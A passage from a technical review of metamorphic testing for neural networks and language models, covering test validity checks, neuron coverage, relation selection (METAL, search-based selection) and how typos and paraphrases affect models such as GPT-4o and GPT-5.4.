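Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, instead call an input valid if a human expert can confidently give it one of the labels the network uses. In their study of five generators, including DeepXplore and DLFuzz, automatic filters accepted 84% of the generated images. The filters agreed with 220 human assessors in 78% of cases and had trouble with more complex images. Because the filters were autoencoders, the 78% doesn't measure how well dropout would agree with human assessors.

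By this definition, the uncertainty check can reject good tests. A network trained on few images of dimly lit mugs will be uncertain about darkened ones, so HOMRS will discard the chain that would have exposed this weakness.

The check can also accept tests with the wrong expected answer. Slanting and blurring a handwritten 4 may close its top and turn it into a 9. A person or a good network would confidently read it as a 9, so the image is valid and the profile stays high, but HOMRS counts the changed answer as a failure. Riccio and Tonella found that generated images don't always keep their original label, even when they are valid. The five human raters in the first version would have caught this because they had to name the digit. Replacing them made the check less work to run but removed the only test of the label.

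*Multi-Objective Metamorphic Follow-up Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Systems* (Arrieta, 2022) uses uncertainty for the opposite purpose, picking follow-up tests that are likely to fail based on how uncertain the network is about the source images. On three image classifiers and five relations, the method beat a baseline by 17% to 59% on average in hypervolume, a measure of the quality of a whole Pareto front. If uncertainty predicts failure, a limit on uncertainty removes some of the tests most likely to fail along with the ruined images. HOMRS can't separate the two without a person or a second source of evidence about the image.

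The check also requires a network trained with dropout. Tambon and colleagues consider this a very small limitation because adding dropout is easy, but a tester who receives a finished network can't add it without retraining.

### Does neuron coverage track failures?

HOMRS and its competitors all treat neuron coverage as a sign of thorough testing, though DeepEvolution's results had already given reason to doubt this. Ben Braiek and Khomh tried seven coverage-guided search algorithms on the digit network, all starting from the same 100 images. Those images alone covered 50.9% of the neurons.

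| Search algorithm | Neuron coverage | Failures found |
|---|---|---|
| Bat | 96.4% | 963 |
| Cuckoo search | 96.1% | 3,499 |
| Whale | 95.9% | 3,601 |
| Moth-flame | 95.1% | 2,955 |
| Grey wolf | 94.6% | 2,411 |
| Particle swarm | 94.0% | 2,913 |
| Multi-verse | 90.1% | 774 |

The algorithm with the highest coverage found the second-fewest failures, about a quarter as many as the algorithm whose coverage was half a point lower.

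HOMRS shows the same pattern. In the first version, the ordinary test images alone activated 97.2% of the neurons, which left little room for improvement. Twenty random chains reached 99.6% coverage and a kill ratio of 70%, while the five optimised chains reached 99.7% and 95%. Tambon and colleagues concluded that coverage is a poor proxy for how well the tests exercise a network. A neuron counts as active when its output passes a threshold, whether or not the network's answer is right.

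They still used a coverage score, and the choice of score made some difference. When they replaced neuron coverage with a measure of how unusual an image's neuron activity is compared with the training data, the kill ratio on test images fell from 78% to 67% for digits and from 41% to 37% for house numbers.

Tambon and colleagues also draw their doubts about coverage from Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), who compared coverage with the number of defects found and the naturalness of the test images. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) re-examined an experiment in which a coverage-driven generator had done worse than a rival method.

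Those studies assumed that the tester knows the right answers. Zhou, Poon and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of neuron coverage metrics*, therefore used metamorphic relations to examine common neuron coverage measures when the right answers are not available. Some of the measures correlated usefully with how comprehensive a set of tests was, but they were not robust enough. A tester could still use such a measure to notice that a set of tests leaves much of a network inactive, but it is a doubtful target for a search, which will raise the measure even where doing so does not reveal real failures.

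HOMRS's similarity score may be the more promising of its two neuron measures. It depends on what changes between the source run and the follow-up run, as do *Metamorphic Coverage* and the distances that Cao and colleagues measured in ordinary programs. The first version's optimised sets had a similarity of 0.73, against 0.84 for random sets of either size, and the gap in coverage was much smaller. But HOMRS optimises for low similarity and a high kill ratio together, so this result doesn't show that low similarity leads to a high kill ratio. A tester could check by searching for low similarity alone and then counting the failures.

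## Choosing relations for testing language models

HOMRS searches for combinations of small changes that make a network misclassify a picture. Testers of language models do much the same with text, using typos, synonyms and extra words. The model receives an instruction, such as "say whether this review is positive or negative", and a passage. The tester usually keeps the instruction fixed, edits the passage and compares the two answers. An edit that keeps the meaning, such as replacing a word in a film review with a synonym, should leave the label unchanged.

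Labels are easy to compare, but two good summaries of the same article rarely share their wording. Testers therefore run both summaries through a sentence encoder, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The output relation holds if the similarity of the two lists, which is at most 1, exceeds a threshold.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026), in *LLMORPH*, describe a test of the model GPT-4o that works like this.

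1. The passage states that the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque. The question asks which geological features glaciers form, and the instruction tells the model to use only the passage and to answer "unknown" if it can't.
2. GPT-4o answers "unknown". This is correct, because the passage names the place where a glacier forms and not something that a glacier makes.
3. The tester adds random spaces to the input, which should not change the answer.
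4. GPT-4o now answers "cirque", so the test reports a violation.

### METAL's stock of relations

Hyun, Guo and Babar (2023), in *METAL*, assembled an early collection of such relations and tested Google's PaLM, GPT-3.5 and the smallest Llama 2. Their tool has 13 kinds of edit. Twelve appear below, and the other adds a sentence about the user's gender, age, race or orientation to test for unfair treatment.

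| Level | Edits that should keep the meaning | Edits that should change it |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | Replace, delete, add, swap or shuffle letters; add spaces; write "4ppl3" for "apple" | none |
| Words | Use synonyms; add random words | Use antonyms |
| Sentences | Remove sentences | Replace sentences |

The two outputs must match for an edit in the middle column and differ for one in the right-hand column. For summaries, a match means a similarity of at least 0.6. Two summaries with a similarity of 0.7 would match in METAL but not in Cho and colleagues' tool, which requires 0.8.

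METAL uses ten edits for each of six tasks and makes each edit in four ways, with ordinary code or with one of the three language models. That gives 240 relations. (A 2025 follow-up puts the number of edit functions behind these 240 at 42.)

The language models often made poor edits. When asked to insert synonyms into a question about what is bad for the body, one produced the phrase "regretful for the dead body". An edit like this may well change a model's answer, but we learn nothing about the model from that change. METAL therefore multiplies each relation's failure rate, the share of tests that violate it, by a measure of how close the edited text is to the original.

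The best relations differed by task. The next table lists the three edits with the largest Shapley values, which measure how much a relation adds, on average, to groups of other relations.

| Task | Strongest edits |
|---|---|
| Toxicity detection | "4ppl3" spelling, added letters, deleted letters |
| Sentiment | Shuffled letters, added letters, deleted letters |
| News classification | Added spaces, "4ppl3" spelling, deleted letters |
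| Question answering | Synonyms, added words, typos |
| Summaries | Synonyms, added words, "4ppl3" spelling |
| Information retrieval | Added words, typos, antonyms |

No edit was among the top three for more than half of the tasks. Letter edits did best on the classification tasks, whose inputs were often only a sentence or two, and word edits did best where the model had to write something. Failure rates were sometimes too high to show much difference between edits. Llama 2, for example, failed 99% of the tests on summaries.

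### Searching for a cheap group of relations

Running all 240 relations on many texts is expensive because companies charge for language models by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing* (Hyun, Ali and Babar, 2025) therefore presents a method that searches for a group of relations that exposes many failures and uses few tokens. Like HOMRS, the method builds composite relations.

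To create a group, the program picks some of the 240 relations at random, shuffles them and puts "and" or "or" between each pair of neighbours. "And" joins two relations into a composite, and "or" separates them. Suppose relation 10 deletes letters, relation 2 swaps them and relation 5 replaces them. The sequence "10 and 2 or 5" then describes a group of two relations. One is a composite that deletes and swaps letters in the same text, and the other only replaces letters. A group may hold 3 to 30 relations, each with one to four edits.

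A genetic algorithm improves these groups over many rounds. Crossover cuts two groups and swaps their ends. Mutation adds, removes or replaces a whole relation, or changes how the edits are combined, for example by splitting a composite into its two parts.

Each group gets two scores. The first is its cost, the total number of tokens that go into and come out of the model during the tests. The second is the average, over the relations in the group, of

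failure rate × similarity of the edited text to the original.

Hyun and colleagues illustrate the product with the review "Nothing - All good for purpose".

| Edited review | Failure rate | Similarity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nohting! - All god for purpoes" | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| "Nohin! - All od fr purpe" | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

The second edit has twice the failure rate of the first, but the product ranks it far lower because a person could hardly read the result either. The METAL paper had presented almost the same mangled review as a genuine failure because the model's label changed from "positive" to "negative".

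Hyun and colleagues ran the search with Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, both from 2024, on two tasks, labelling the sentiment of texts and summarising them. They compared random search with four genetic algorithms. One adds the two scores together with equal weight, and the other three, SPEA2, MOEA/D and NSGA-II (which HOMRS also uses), look for trade-offs between them. In each round, an algorithm tested 100 groups on 50 texts drawn from 600 Amazon reviews and news items. The researchers repeated each search 30 times. Each run had 1,200 rounds, though the paper's list of settings gives 2,000.

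All four algorithms clearly beat random search on both models and both tasks, but which did best depends on the measure. MOEA/D found the groups with the best scores, followed closely by the algorithm with a single combined score. MOEA/D also did well on sentiment in hypervolume, which rewards a wide range of good trade-offs, but it had the lowest hypervolume on summaries, where NSGA-II's was nearly twice as high. For Gemini's summaries, however, there was no significant difference in hypervolume between the three trade-off algorithms in the overall test.

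MOEA/D was also the slowest. One repetition on the sentiment task took 13 to 19 hours, compared with about 4 to 6 hours for the other genetic algorithms, and on summaries it took nearly ten times as long. Hyun and colleagues suggest MOEA/D for uses such as medicine, where thoroughness justifies the longer run time, and the combined score for small companies.

### Three "silver bullets"

The same three edits appeared in the 20 best groups from every algorithm, for both models and both tasks: respelling words (such as "meet" as "m33t"), inserting random words, and replacing words with synonyms. Hyun and colleagues call them silver bullets because, unlike the edits in METAL's ranking, they seemed to work everywhere.

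"Everywhere" here means two tasks and two models, and newer models have since replaced both of those. The scoring is another reason for doubt, because averaging the relations' scores ignores whether they expose the same failures. Suppose three relations, whose edits all keep the text equally close to the original, produce the following violations on ten reviews.

| Relation | Reviews on which it is violated | Failure rate |
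|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 0.3 |
| B | 1, 2, 3 | 0.3 |
| C | 4, 5 | 0.2 |

The group A and B averages 0.30 and exposes problems on three reviews, while A and C averages 0.25 and exposes problems on five. The search ranks A and B higher, although B exposes problems only on reviews where A already does. The kill ratio in HOMRS would rank A and C higher, since it counts the inputs on which at least one relation fails.

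Dropping the lowest-scoring relation from a group can't reduce the group's average score, and it always saves tokens. So on a fixed set of texts, the best groups are always as small as the rules allow, which here means three relations. A tester could find them without a search by scoring each relation separately. For the 240 single relations and 50 texts, this takes 12,000 runs on edited texts and 50 on the originals. The search can also choose from composites, which are far more numerous, but these made up only about a third of the relations in the groups that the four genetic algorithms returned.

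A pilot run raises another question. On Gemini's sentiment labels, the combined score, which the algorithm tries to make small, settled at about 0.05. The published formula is

½ · (1 − average product) + ½ · (token cost on a scale from 0 to 1).

Even with a token cost of zero, a value of 0.05 requires an average product of 0.9. That would mean Gemini violated the relations on at least 90% of the texts after edits that barely changed them. METAL's relations averaged between 0.09 and 0.35 on a similar measure. Unless the code differs from the formula, many of Gemini's violations were probably not mistakes.

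Combining two kinds of edit in one test may cause false failures. A letter swap should preserve the label and an antonym should change it, but the right expectation is unclear when a review contains both. Suppose a tester takes the review "The room was clean and the staff were friendly", changes "clean" to "dirty" and swaps two letters. Some people would still call the result positive and others would not. Hyun and colleagues acknowledge that they could not settle the expected output in such cases, and they used the sentence encoder to judge which kind of edit the result resembled more. If the encoder rates the two versions as similar, the expected label stays the same, and a model that reasonably answers "negative" fails.

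### The same edits in a larger study

Cho and colleagues (2025) provide an independent check, because they reused METAL's text edits and also tested Llama 3.1 70B, along with GPT-4 and Hermes 2. They searched 1,024 papers, collected 191 relations for language tasks and ran 36 of them in about 561,000 tests. The four tasks were question answering, sentiment, relation extraction (naming how two entities in a text are connected) and inference (deciding whether one statement follows from another). On average, 18% of the tests produced a violation. The table shows some of the relations.

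| Change to the text | Expected effect on the answer | Tests with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Swap two entities in a one-way relationship | Opposite relationship | 80% |
| Remove keywords | Different | 39% |
| Use antonyms | Different | 27% |
| Replace letters at random | Same | 23% |
| Use synonyms | Same | 19% |
| Insert words | Same | 17% |
| Paraphrase | Same | 17% |
| Respell as in "m33t" | Same | 11% |
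| Join two statements that each imply the conclusion | Same | 2% |

The "m33t" spelling had a lower failure rate than 25 of the other relations and the lowest of the seven letter edits. Synonyms and inserted words were near the average. Hyun and colleagues also weight failures by similarity, which these rates do not, so the rankings could differ for that reason alone. Still, an edit that is strong on every task should not fall in the bottom third when the tasks change. Inserting words has the most support of the three, because Cho and colleagues list it among the relations that combine many violations with few false alarms.

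Cho and colleagues checked a sample of violations by hand and found that about 62% were real failures and the rest were false alarms. They sampled three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, so a relation with ten violations counted as much as one with thousands, and the share of real failures among all violations could be quite different. If it were also 62%, about 11% of all tests would have exposed a real failure. The false-alarm rate ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

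The most common cause of false alarms was an edit that changed the text too much or too little. For example, one edit misspelled "capital" as "apitpul" in "What is the capital of Chile?" Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms arose because the encoder did not treat "unknown" as equivalent to a longer reply with the same meaning. In relation extraction, 24% arose because more than one answer was right, as with Charles II, who was both the son and the successor of Charles I.

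Rerunning a test does not reliably separate real failures from false alarms. Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 violations nine more times. Only 28% failed in all ten runs, and 38% failed in five or fewer, so for many pairs of texts the verdict depends on chance. Real failures and false alarms failed every time at similar rates, 21% and 23%. When a badly edited text caused the false alarm, the bad edit was still there in every rerun, and 46% of these false alarms failed in all ten runs.

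The tests also missed most of the model's errors, which the researchers could count because they had labels for the original texts. The model's first answer was wrong in about 37% of the tests, but the relation exposed only about a quarter of these cases. In the rest, the model usually made a similar mistake on the edited text. In another 11% of all tests, the model answered correctly at first but then violated the relation. Testing with only the labels for the original texts would not have found these violations.

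Terragni suggests running the same five to ten relations whenever the model or the instruction changes and watching whether the violation rate moves. This use depends less on whether each violation is a real error. If bad edits to the inputs cause a steady share of the violations, a jump from 18% to 25% probably comes from the new model or instruction. This is safest for tasks with fixed labels, since on free text a new model that phrases its answers differently could also move the rate.

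### What still exposes failures in 2026

Typos still cause errors in much newer models. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered 10% of the words in each question, either replacing one letter with a neighbouring one on the keyboard or swapping it with the next letter. The four question sets covered reading, everyday physical knowledge, the likely continuation of a text, and school mathematics. The table gives average accuracy. "Thinking" means GPT-5.4 reasons at length before it answers.

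| Model | Original text | Wrong keys | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, thinking | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

GPT-5.4 with thinking lost 14.7 points of accuracy under typos, so at least 14.7% of its answers went from right to wrong. The relation "a few typos should not change the answer" fails at least that often for this model. The same model without thinking did better under typos.

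Filler such as "um" or "you know" had almost no effect on the open models. On the mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-9B fell from 84.5% to 56.9% with swapped letters and only to 84.0% with filler. This shows that extra length alone does little harm, but it doesn't refute the claim about added words, because filler is milder than the random words in METAL. According to Zhu and colleagues, a misspelt word breaks into unusual tokens that draw the model's attention away from the rest of the question, while "um" is a familiar token that leaves the neighbouring tokens intact.

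Part of the drop in accuracy on mathematics may be a false alarm. When swapped characters fell on a number, 77% of the answers that had been right became wrong, compared with 33% otherwise. But a swap that turns 48 into 84 changes the problem, and a model that solves the new problem correctly has made no mistake. A valid relation should leave numbers unchanged, and probably names too.

The effect of typos also depends on which part of the text they hit. Zhu and colleagues took problems that contain an irrelevant sentence and scrambled either the useful text or an equally long piece of the irrelevant text. Accuracy fell by 21.0 points when they scrambled the useful text and by 2.5 points when they scrambled the irrelevant text. A relation's failure rate therefore depends on how much of each passage is needed to answer the question, which helps to explain why rankings change between tasks.

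Two studies of smaller models also find typos the most damaging of the everyday edits. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) covers 41 models that sort users' requests by purpose. Typos also varied most in their effect, while lower-case text and missing punctuation changed almost nothing. The model that was most accurate on clean text lost nearly nine times as much accuracy to typos as a later model from the same family. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), heavy typos changed 16.0% of the decisions of a model with 0.8 billion weights and 6.0% of those of a model with 9 billion. For the smaller model, the share was 28% on one set of inference questions but at most 3% on descriptions of patients, where several clues point to the same answer.

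Edits to program code seem to expose fewer errors. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) tests whether models can judge if a code rewrite preserves behaviour. GPT-5.4 and a smaller open model, GPT-OSS-20B, performed about as well after six harmless edits, such as an added comment or import, as they did on the original code. Added local variables caused most of GPT-5.4's few errors, and added comments caused none. As with renamed variables, false alarms should be rarer than with synonyms, but a model may also pass because it saw the examples in training.

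### Relations for agents

An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, often using other software. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as reasoning agents, though they only solved written science and mathematics problems and used no tools. The paper used eight relations. One left the problem unchanged, to show how much answers vary by chance. The others paraphrased it, reordered its facts, lengthened it, shortened it, set it in an academic context, set it in a business context, or added a contrast with a different scenario.

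The academic and business settings made little difference to most models. Only the added contrast hurt every model, lowering the score, which measures similarity to a reference solution, by 0.09 to 0.45. But de Zarzà and colleagues say the contrast does not strictly preserve the meaning, so the relation with the most violations is also the one whose validity is most doubtful.

The rest of the evidence is thin. The study used 19 problems and tested each model once on each version. The similarity score can fall when a solution is correct but worded differently. Answers were limited to 1,024 tokens, which may have cut off models that reason at length. The main finding, that larger models are less steady, holds for Qwen3 but not for gpt-oss, whose larger model was steadier than the smaller one on all three measures of stability.

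For agents that act, *ReliabilityBench* (2026) proposes an output relation that compares the state the agent leaves behind instead of its words. If two differently worded requests ask for the same meeting, the calendar should contain the same meeting after both runs. Both runs pass even if one checks the calendar first and the other writes to the guests first. Comparing states avoids the sentence encoder and its thresholds, which caused many of the false alarms in free text. However, the tester has to decide which parts of the state to compare. If the check covers only the calendar, an agent that books the right meeting but sends every guest three invitations still passes.

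Terragni proposes the relation that changing the order in which a system's agents run should not alter the final answer. Like the relations for composite edits, this one needs a condition. Two agents that look up a flight and a hotel independently can run in either order, but if the hotel agent needs the arrival date from the flight agent, reversing the order can change the answer even when the system has no fault.
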